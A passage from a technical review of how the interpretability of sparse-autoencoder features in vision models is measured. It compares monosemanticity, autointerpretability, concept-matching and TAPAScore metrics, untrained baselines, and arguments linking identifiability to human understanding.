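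The choice of encoder seems to have less effect on which of two features scores higher. In the human study, scores from either encoder matched the majority about equally often. Both encoders might still share a bias towards objects, which would lower the scores of texture features, as with MIS and the clarity score.

The scale becomes a problem when researchers compare scores across kinds of data. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) report monosemanticity scores of 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text in one layer of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. They take this as a sign that single-concept features are harder to learn for images. The gap would mean less if unrelated texts had a higher average similarity than unrelated images.

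### Predicting activity from a description

Similar images don't guarantee that anyone can say what they have in common. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, test this with a vision version of the autointerpretability score, which Steven Bills and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023. For each feature, the procedure has four steps:

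1. LLaVA 1.5, a model that can describe pictures, writes a caption for each cell of a 4 × 4 grid laid over every image.
2. A language model reads the captions of five images that strongly activate the feature, together with the feature's activation in each cell on a scale from 0 to 10. It then writes a one-sentence explanation.
3. The language model reads this explanation and the captions of ten new images, five that strongly activate the feature and five random ones. It predicts the activation in each of the 160 cells.
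4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

The explanation for one feature of an SAE on bird photographs was green vegetation, specifically the textures and shapes of leaves, grass and plants. The language model predicted 9 for several cells whose true value was 5, and 0 for cells whose true value was 1 or 2. The feature still scored 0.76 because the score is a correlation, which doesn't depend on scale.

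Shuffling the captions among the cells lowered the average score in one setting from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions carry the information. The language model doesn't need to be large. Versions of Gemma 4, Google's family of open models, scored 0.33 with 4 billion parameters, 0.35 with 12 billion and 0.33 with 26 billion, but only 0.20 with 2 billion.

There is little human evidence. Chiaburu and colleagues asked people to explain two features, one for branches and one for water, and to predict their activations on a scale from 0 to 2. After the researchers removed unusable responses, 16 participants remained. The language model did better than the average participant on both features (0.66 against 0.51 for branches, 0.88 against 0.63 for water). Across the test images, its scores correlated with the participants' at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. This suggests that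 the same images are hard for people and for the language model. The study can't show whether the same features are hard for both to describe, because it tested only two features and both had obvious names.

A low score may also result from the captions' limits. They describe only texture, shape and colour within one cell, so a feature for an object's pose or its position in the picture could score near zero even if a person recognised it at once. Because half the test images are random, a vague explanation can get a decent score just by separating the images that strongly activate the feature from the rest.

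### Why the metrics disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 SAEs with 12,288 atoms each, one for each combination of three SAE types, three encoders and three data sets. The SAE types were TopK, matching pursuit and "vanilla" (the standard ReLU SAE). The encoders were DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer. The data sets were CUB-200 (bird photographs), 100 classes of ImageNet, and Caltech 101 (object photographs). Each row below averages the nine SAEs of one type.

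| SAE type | Features active | R² | Coherence | Monosemanticity | Autointerpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 50% | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

Reconstruction is clearly no guide to describability here, because TopK and matching pursuit reconstruct about equally well but score 0.08 and 0.35.

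The comparison also included the OOD score, which measures how far atoms lie from the nearest real patch vector, and connectivity, the share of feature pairs that are ever active on the same image. Only the three correlations among sparsity, coherence and the OOD score were beyond ±0.6. Two of these had the unexpected sign, since SAEs with more overlapping atoms had sparser codes and atoms closer to real patch vectors. Neither monosemanticity nor autointerpretability correlated strongly with any other metric. Their values for the 27 SAEs give a correlation of about −0.33 between the two, which isn't significant at the 5% level.

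Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single metric of this kind is enough to verify interpretability. They may well be right, but the correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Connectivity was exactly 1 for 23 of the 27 SAEs, so it was unlikely to correlate with anything. The SAEs also form three groups by type, and the correlations with unexpected signs come mostly from the vanilla group, which has dense codes, low coherence and high OOD scores.

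The monosemanticity values also have two specific problems. First, Chiaburu and colleagues used the printed formula, which divides by the number of pairs and therefore gives lower values to features that are rarely active. This alone could explain why the sparsest SAEs have the lowest values, and why DINOv2's own units (0.060) scored higher than the features of a vanilla SAE (0.050). The autointerpretability scores had the opposite order, with 0.28 for the units and 0.35 for the SAE features. Second, they computed the similarities with a different encoder for each model: SigLIP for the vision transformer's features, DINOv2 for SigLIP's, and the vision transformer for DINOv2's. Vanilla SAEs scored 0.081 to 0.106 for the vision transformer and 0.003 to 0.015 for SigLIP, which may reflect the scale of the similarities more than the features. A fair test of whether coherent features are easy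 to describe would use the weighted average and one encoder throughout, and compare single features rather than SAE averages.

### Matching features to labels

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses existing human labels, so it needs neither a similarity model nor a language model. The labels come from CUB-200, which has 312 attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. A feature counts as present in an image if its activation is above zero.

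The simplest method matches each attribute to the feature with the highest F₁ score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the feature's images that have the attribute) and recall (the share of the attribute's images on which the feature is active). This works badly when an SAE splits a concept into several features, so Klotz and colleagues also match attributes to small groups of features. Their algorithm picks the best feature, sets aside the images it covers, and looks for the feature that best covers the rest. A group counts as active on an image if any of its features is. The search stops after three features, or sooner if F₁ no longer improves.

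Suppose images 1 to 10 show an attribute. Feature A is active on images 1 to 6, and feature B on images 7 to 11. Alone, A has an F₁ of 0.75 and B has an F₁ of 0.53. The algorithm picks A first, then adds B, which covers the four remaining images with one false positive. Together they have a precision of 10/11 and a recall of 1, so F₁ rises to 0.95.

Groups of features beat single features for all SAE types. When the algorithm could use up to 20 features, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five. But the "any member" rule suits only some kinds of splitting. It can join a feature for striped sparrows to one for striped woodpeckers. The paper motivates the method with the example of building "striped belly" from a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies, but the rule can't do this because it would also match stripes elsewhere on the bird and bellies without stripes.

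Larger dictionaries also match better by chance. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Even the best SAEs scored well below linear classifiers trained directly on the representation, so the encoders contain attribute information that the SAEs don't separate into features.

The score only measures matches to concepts that someone has annotated, and some of the labels are wrong or oddly specific. For instance, the features matched to "orange upperparts" were most active on orange birds, but in three of the four top images the orange was on the underside. A person would probably call this group "orange" and find it easy to understand, yet those images count as errors in the score.

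### Changing one attribute at a time

A good match can also arise merely because things occur together. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used the image editor Flux2 to make pairs of images meant to differ in only one respect. synCUB has 2,933 pairs of bird images in which one attribute changes, such as a breast from solid to striped. synCOCO has 2,534 pairs of scenes in which one kind of object is removed. People checked every synCOCO pair, but in synCUB they mainly checked pairs that a classifier had flagged. In a blind check of unflagged synCUB pairs, they rejected 10.7%, so roughly a tenth of that set may be faulty.

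The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, uses the groups found by matching. For each pair, the response of a group is +1 if the edit switches it on, −1 if it switches it off, and 0 otherwise. With Δ_add as the average response of the group for the added attribute, and Δ_rem as that of the group for the removed attribute,

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem.

For example, suppose the groups for the added attributes switch on in 40% of pairs and off in 5%. Then Δ_add is 0.35. If the groups for the removed attributes switch off in 30% of pairs and on in 10%, Δ_rem is −0.20 and the score is 0.55. The highest possible score is 2 on synCUB but 1 on synCOCO, where nothing is added. A feature that weakens without reaching zero counts as unchanged.

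Unlike Stevens and colleagues' edits to CLIP's features, these edits change the image and leave the model alone. They therefore test what a feature responds to, not how the model uses it.

A feature group could also get a good score if it reacted to any edit. Klotz and colleagues measured how often groups matched to untouched attributes switched on or off. The average was 12% on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB, which they consider low. But 21% is still a fair amount of switching for edits meant to change only one attribute, though imperfect edits may cause some of it.

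### Dictionary size

Klotz and colleagues tested dictionaries with 128 to 4,096 features on CLIP and DINOv2. On CLIP's representations of birds, the corrected matching score was highest at 256 features for Matryoshka SAEs, 512 for BatchTopK (which fixes the average number of active features over a batch of images), 2,048 for TopK and 4,096 for JumpReLU.

TAPAScore followed the matching score for the first two types. For TopK, TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply while the matching score kept improving. The larger TopK dictionaries therefore had features that coincided with attributes but did not respond properly when those attributes changed. On COCO, the two scores rose together up to about 512 to 1,024 features. The matching score then held steady or improved, while TAPAScore declined for all types except Matryoshka, where it peaked at 2,048 features. Across SAEs, the two scores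 correlated positively on birds, but on COCO the correlation was near zero for groups and negative for single features.

Klotz and colleagues recommend moderately sized dictionaries. This advice fits their results with CLIP better than those with DINOv2, where the decline was milder and Matryoshka SAEs responded best at the largest sizes. The advice also depends on the amount of data. CUB-200 has only about 6,000 training images, and the reconstruction error of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on its test images rose with dictionary size, a sign of overfitting. A peak at 256 or 512 features, fewer than the number of units in CLIP's representation, is weak evidence about SAEs with tens of thousands of features and far more training data.

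### Untrained and random baselines

If an SAE with random weights scores nearly the same as a trained one, the score isn't evidence that training found anything. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations. The matching score dropped clearly in both controls, and TAPAScore fell to nearly zero. The monosemanticity score, averaged over all features, hardly changed. Another metric, which measures whether neighbouring images in the original representation remain neighbours in the SAE's code, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

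The monosemanticity score can still be useful for comparing two features, which is the use that Pach and colleagues tested with people. But a high average score is weak evidence that the SAE has learned anything beyond what CLIP already provides. CLIP places similar images close together, so the images furthest along almost any direction in its representation may look alike, even if that direction comes from an untrained feature.

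Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used more demanding controls, though only on language models. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with part of each SAE fixed or constrained. In one version, the atoms stayed at their random starting directions. In another, the encoder kept its random starting weights. In a third, the atoms could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

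| Test on language models | Random baseline | Trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting labels from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |

These baselines are not completely random, because the rest of each SAE still learns. Even with fixed atoms, the encoder can learn when each feature should be active, and the interpretability score depends on this. A cosine limit of 0.8 also lets an atom turn by 37 degrees, enough to give it a component of 0.6 in some useful direction. The results show that SAEs with largely random atoms can score well on these tests, but not that trained SAEs are no better than chance.

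Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data whose true features were known. They generated the data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, all four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered only 7–9%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. SAEs with similar reconstruction quality can therefore recover almost all of the true features or almost none.

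The vision results of Chiaburu and colleagues may contain an accidental baseline of this kind. Their vanilla SAEs for DINOv2 had a coherence of 0.3146 on all three data sets, and those for the other two encoders had 0.2111 in all six cases, although training on different data should give different dictionaries. These values are close to the largest overlap expected among 12,288 random directions, which is about 0.29 in DINOv2's 384 dimensions and 0.21 in the other encoders' 768, so the atoms probably stayed close to their random starting points. Yet the vanilla SAEs averaged 0.26 on autointerpretability, over three times the TopK average. The caption-shuffling test checks whether the descriptions matter, so it doesn't show whether an SAE had to learn its atoms to get its score.

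### One feature, four questions

A feature from Klotz and colleagues' COCO experiments shows why the scores can disagree. The algorithm matched it to the label "sports ball". The feature's top four images were all related to tennis, but only two clearly showed a ball, and only one had the label.

The monosemanticity score measures how coherent a feature's images are, and here they are probably coherent. Autointerpretability measures how well a description predicts the feature's activity, and "tennis" might predict it quite well if the captions mention courts and rackets. The matching score measures how closely the feature follows an annotated concept, and it follows "sports ball" poorly. TAPAScore measures whether the feature responds to a controlled change. If an editor removed the ball but left the court and player, the feature would probably stay active.

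These answers are compatible, and which one matters depends on the use. A tennis feature may be good enough for browsing what a model represents, but it can't be relied on to suppress balls. Only the last two scores passed the untrained control, and they need labels or edited images, which exist for few concepts. Of the four, only the monosemanticity score has been compared directly with human judgments across many features, and the people in that study judged only similarity.

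## Are identified features easier to understand?

Identifiability theorems describe when a method recovers latent factors, and people don't appear in them. Connecting recovery to understanding takes a separate argument with four premises:

1. Images arise from latent factors, only a few of which are active in any one image.
2. The vision model retains these factors in its representation.
3. The method recovers each factor singly, up to order, scale and sign.
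4. People understand single factors better than mixtures.

If all four premises are true, the recovered features should be easier to understand than features that mix the factors. Identifiability theory covers the first three. The last is a claim about people, so only experiments with people can test it.

### An assumption in place of ground truth

Klindt and colleagues state the last premise as an assumption. They argue, for example, that a neuron selective for elephants is easier to interpret than one that responds to both elephants and balls. They need the assumption because the true factors behind photographs are unknown, so researchers can't directly check whether a model has recovered them.

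Let I be a score between 0 and 1 for how interpretable a unit is, and let a representation's score be the average over its units. Klindt and colleagues give the true factors a score of 1 by definition. They then assume that for any two different factors and non-zero weights a and b,

I(a·zᵢ + b·zⱼ) < 1.

Reordering the units doesn't change their average score, so the true factors score 1 in any order. Nearly every other linear map mixes factors in at least one unit, which brings the average below 1. A researcher could therefore look for the highest-scoring representation and expect to find the true factors without having seen them.

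MIS suits this purpose because it does not depend on the order, scale or sign of the units, which are exactly what permutation ambiguity leaves undetermined. It uses only the images at the two ends of a unit's ranking, so rescaling the unit by a positive factor has no effect. Reversing a unit's sign swaps the strong and weak references and also swaps the two queries, and the two swaps cancel in the formula.

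But the assumption only implies that mixtures score below 1. It doesn't rank one mixture against another, so an SAE that scores 0.92 need not be closer to the true factors than one that scores 0.88. The average also doesn't penalize missing factors. If every unit copied the elephant factor, the representation would score 1 even though it didn't represent the balls. An SAE has to reconstruct its input, which rules out this extreme case, but near-duplicates of its clearest features could still raise its average.

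### Counterexamples to the premises

Not all factors are sparse. Every photograph has some brightness and some camera angle, for example. A list of active factors may also leave out which ones belong together. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a blue triangle and a red square. If the representation adds one vector for each colour and shape, this scene has the same representation as a red triangle and a blue square, so someone who fully understood all four features could still not know the colour of the triangle.

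Models also discard factors. Contrastive training often pairs an image with a mirrored copy, which trains the encoder to represent both the same way. The encoder may then lose which way a bird is facing, and no later method can recover this from the representation. Even a factor that the model retains may not be separated from other factors. If stripes and grass always occur together, one atom for both fits the data as well as two separate ones.

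The premise about people can fail when a factor is real but unfamiliar, such as the strength of JPEG compression. Compression strength varies independently of what a photograph shows, and a unit in a model could represent it. Participants who saw nine heavily compressed photographs and nine lightly compressed ones would probably look for a common object, fail to find one, and score near chance.

Colin and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain why people found the features of foundation models harder to interpret. These models may have developed "superhuman" features, which help with the task but make little sense to people. This is one possible reading of their results, and they didn't test whether the obscure features correspond to real factors.

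A mixture can also be easy to understand. Suppose a unit adds the strength of stripes to the strength of a horse-like shape, each between 0 and 1. A zebra scores 2, while a plain horse and a tiger score 1 each. The top images are all zebras, so participants would do very well in the forced-choice task. A unit for stripes alone would have zebras, tigers, shirts and pedestrian crossings among its top images, which look less alike. MIS could well rank the mixture above the single factor, contrary to the assumption.

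Harder trials would show the mixture, because people who had learned "zebra" couldn't predict that a horse and a tiger activate the unit equally. One could also argue that "zebra" is the true factor and stripes are only part of it. But then whether a unit is a mixture depends on which list of factors we choose, and people can find more than one list natural.

### Unique solutions without meaning

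A unique solution need not be meaningful, as principal component analysis (PCA) shows. PCA finds uncorrelated directions in order of their variance, and these directions are unique up to sign if the variances all differ.

Let size z₁ and stripes z₂ each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and let the representation be any rotation of the two. The principal components are then

(z₁ + z₂)/√2, with variance 1.6, and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, with variance 0.4.

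These two components are the same 45-degree mixtures that made single units ambiguous. With enough data, every run finds them, so the MCC between runs is 1, even though neither one represents size alone or stripes alone.

Human evidence of this problem comes from a 2012 language study by Brian Murphy and others, which Klindt and colleagues describe. The study compared two ways of compressing word statistics into about 300 dimensions. One was singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA and has the same kind of uniqueness, and the other was a non-negative sparse code. Participants had to find the word that didn't belong, such as "elephant" among "one", "two" and "three". Their precision was 46% with singular value decomposition and 92% with the sparse code. Uniqueness evidently wasn't enough to make the dimensions easy to understand, but sparsity and non-negativity helped.

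ICA can also give a unique answer that differs from the factors people would name. Suppose that

stripes = 0.6·size + 0.8·w,

where w is independent of size and at most one of the two is Gaussian. Size and stripes are correlated, so ICA returns size and w instead. The second unit, w = (stripes − 0.6·size)/0.8, measures how much more striped an object is than its size would suggest. An object with size 2 and stripes 1.2 gets a value of 0, while an object of average size with the same stripes gets 1.5. Every successful run returns this unit, but few people would guess its meaning from a set of top images.

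*Mechanistic Independence* (2025) defines factors by their effects on the image instead of their distribution. The true factors may then match none of the statistically independent parts of the representation. For example, making large striped objects more common would change what independent component analysis (ICA) returns, but it would not change the factors under this definition. Which solution is unique therefore depends on the criterion, and people may not care about the features it identifies.

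### Learned directions against single units

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), David Klindt and others looked for directions that are easier to interpret than single units. They scored each direction by the average similarity among its top five images, using LPIPS, an older learned measure of how alike two images look. Their main experiments used an early 256-unit layer of a ResNet-50 trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They grouped the layer's activation vectors with k-means and used the clusters as directions.

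The k-means directions scored higher than the units and than directions from PCA, ICA, non-negative matrix factorisation and a sparse autoencoder. They averaged −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best autoencoder, on an arbitrary scale where higher is better. The number of clusters, from 128 to 512, made no difference. In a simulation of the forced-choice task, the k-means directions were also more predictable than units, whether similarity meant the same colour, the same LPIPS structure or the same category. The gain was largest for colour and smallest for category.

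The same method gave largely similar results on three data sets of visual responses in the brain. Klindt and his co-authors took this as a sign that the brain may use superposition too. In both networks and brains, they also found that some sparse combinations of units were easier to interpret than the individual units, an effect they called feature synergy. This fits the zebra example, although the parts combined here were units, not known factors.

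K-means scored higher than ICA, even though ICA has a uniqueness theorem and k-means can stop at different clusters from different starting points. This fits poorly with the idea that identified features are easier to understand. But the score may favour k-means, because a method that groups images with similar activations will tend to find directions whose top images look alike. Participants also judged only single units, not the new directions, and the LPIPS model's agreement with them reached an AUC of at most 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

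Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, put the comparison to people. In three forced-choice experiments, 481 participants gave 16,835 responses. Two experiments used a ResNet-50 and one used VGG16, an older convolutional network. For each network, they took 80 units from many layers and paired each unit with a dictionary atom in four steps:

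1. Find the 300 images that activate the unit most.
2. Apply non-negative matrix factorisation to the activations of the unit's whole layer on these images, which gives ten atoms.
3. Keep the atom that is the strongest of the ten on the largest number of these images.
4. Rank a set of 2,900 images by this atom, and choose the reference images from the ranking.

Each participant completed 40 trials, either all with units or all with atoms, and saw one unit or atom per trial. The nine strong references were a random sample of the top 150 images, so they showed more variety than the top nine would have. Each unit or atom received about 35 answers per experiment.

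People did consistently better with atoms than with units in all three experiments, which included a control for semantic clues that can give away the answer in the usual task. The advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet-50's atoms were spread over more units than VGG16's, which Colin and colleagues interpret as greater superposition. ResNet-50 was more interpretable than VGG16 when people saw atoms, but this difference did not show when they saw units.

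This is fairly direct evidence for the premise about people. If 180 of a unit's 300 images show donuts and 120 show carrots, the procedure should keep an atom for donuts. One group of participants then sees both donuts and carrots, while the other sees only donuts.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that identifiability helps, because it compares atoms with units rather than an identifiable dictionary with one that isn't. Non-negative factorisation has a unique solution only under certain conditions, such as when some images contain a single part. Choosing the most common of ten atoms may also favour clear patterns, while the units were chosen without regard to clarity.

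### Units that return in other networks

Zhou and Klindt test a consequence of the theory on trained networks. If two networks have both recovered single factors, a unit that tracks one factor should have a close counterpart in the other network. For each unit i, they compute the maximum matching unit score,

MMU(i) = max over j of |corr(fᵢ, f′ⱼ)|,

where j runs over all units of the other network. They then correlate this score with the unit's MIS. The vision test used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and one layer from each of four networks:

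| Network | Units compared |
|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 4,096 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 |
| ViT-B/16 | 768 |
| DINOv2 (small version) | 384 |

In all twelve directed pairs of the four networks, units with higher MIS tended to have closer counterparts in the other network. Zhou and Klindt plot the twelve correlations but don't give their values in the text. They describe the same pattern as weaker in language models. The twelve results aren't independent, because each network's MIS values are used in three of them.

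The comparison of two macaques used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. Both animals, Tito and Chabo, saw 3,200 images.

| Direction | Neurons scored | Correlation | p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tito to Chabo | 110 | 0.158 | 0.099 | −0.03 to 0.34 |
| Chabo to Tito | 58 | 0.135 | 0.312 | −0.13 to 0.38 |

Neither correlation is significant at the 5% level, and the intervals (calculated here from the correlations and sample sizes) include zero. The data are compatible with a weak relationship but don't establish one. Detecting a true correlation of 0.15 with 80% probability would take about 350 neurons. Zhou and Klindt nevertheless count the macaques among three settings in which cleaner units are more likely to have a counterpart.

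### Why the correlation doesn't show causation

Even a strong correlation between MIS and MMU would not show whether identifiability makes features interpretable. Zhou and Klindt use MIS as a proxy for how well a unit isolates one factor, which assumes that people find units that isolate one factor easier to understand. Their result therefore can't test that assumption.

MMU doesn't measure recovery either, because it is 1 whenever both networks have the same units, even if those units are mixtures. Two networks trained on the same photographs may well learn the same mixtures, because the same things appear together in those photographs.

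Shared categories could produce the correlation even if no unit recovered a single factor. VGG-19, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 all learned to classify images into the same ImageNet categories. A unit that responds to dogs will have top images that look alike, which raises its MIS, and other networks that distinguish dogs are likely to have a similar unit. This would happen even if "dog" combined dozens of factors. Units that carry mostly noise would add to the correlation by scoring low on both measures.

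The similarity model may also contribute. MIS relies on DreamSim, which is built on vision models. A unit may score higher simply because it groups images the way vision models generally do, and such a unit is also more likely to have a counterpart. For the language models, Zhou and Klindt used GPT-2's word vectors to avoid circularity, but GPT-2 was one of the three models they tested.

The theorems that predict single-factor units also don't cover these networks, because DINOv2 learned without labels, the VGG-19 layer isn't the one just before the classifier, and ResNet-50 has more units than ImageNet's categories can constrain. Zhou and Klindt advise caution because their idealised framework differs from real systems.

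### Varying identifiability alone

A direct test would vary how well a method identifies factors while holding constant everything else that might affect understanding. Rendered images such as those in 3DIdent would suit this test. Their ten factors vary continuously and are all present in every image, so an experimenter could start with one unit per factor and rotate pairs of units by a chosen angle.

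For independent factors with equal variance, the MCC would fall from 1 to 0.97 at 15 degrees of rotation, 0.87 at 30 degrees and 0.71 at 45 degrees. Rotation loses no information, so reconstruction would stay perfect. Because the factors are always active, the units would be equally dense at every angle. Participants could then predict a unit's value on new images, including some from the middle of its range. If their accuracy fell as the angle grew, mixing would be the likely cause.

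A test on photographs would need two kinds of SAE trained on the same vision model, with equal dictionary sizes, numbers of active features and reconstruction errors, but different agreement between runs. Some existing SAEs nearly meet these conditions. Nelson and colleagues' AbsTopK and regularised SAEs for DINOv2 are equally sparse and reconstruct almost equally well, but their code overlap differs by only about 0.06, which is probably too little for a human study to detect. Choi and colleagues' ConSDL and TopK dictionaries for CLIP have similar sparsity and differ much more in code correlation. Participants would have to judge randomly chosen features from both kinds of SAE without knowing which kind each came from, and the experimenters would have to account for near-duplicate atoms and for how local the features are.

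Neither comparing atoms with units nor matching units across networks is a test of this kind. Colin and colleagues (2026) carried out part of such a test by reporting separate localizability scores for the features that reappeared in a second SAE. Comparing these features with the rest holds reconstruction error and overall sparsity fixed, because all features of an SAE share both.

Repeatable features were no easier to locate. Scoring only these features lowered localizability by an average of 0.3 points across the six models. Models with a larger share of repeatable features didn't have higher localizability either; the correlation was −0.31, which is far from significant.

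This is only a rough test of whether repeatable features are easier to understand. The lenient matching threshold allows two matched atoms to be almost 60 degrees apart. The scores for all features include the repeatable ones, which makes any difference look smaller. Comparing features that closely match in several runs with features that match in none would give a clearer answer from the same kind of data.
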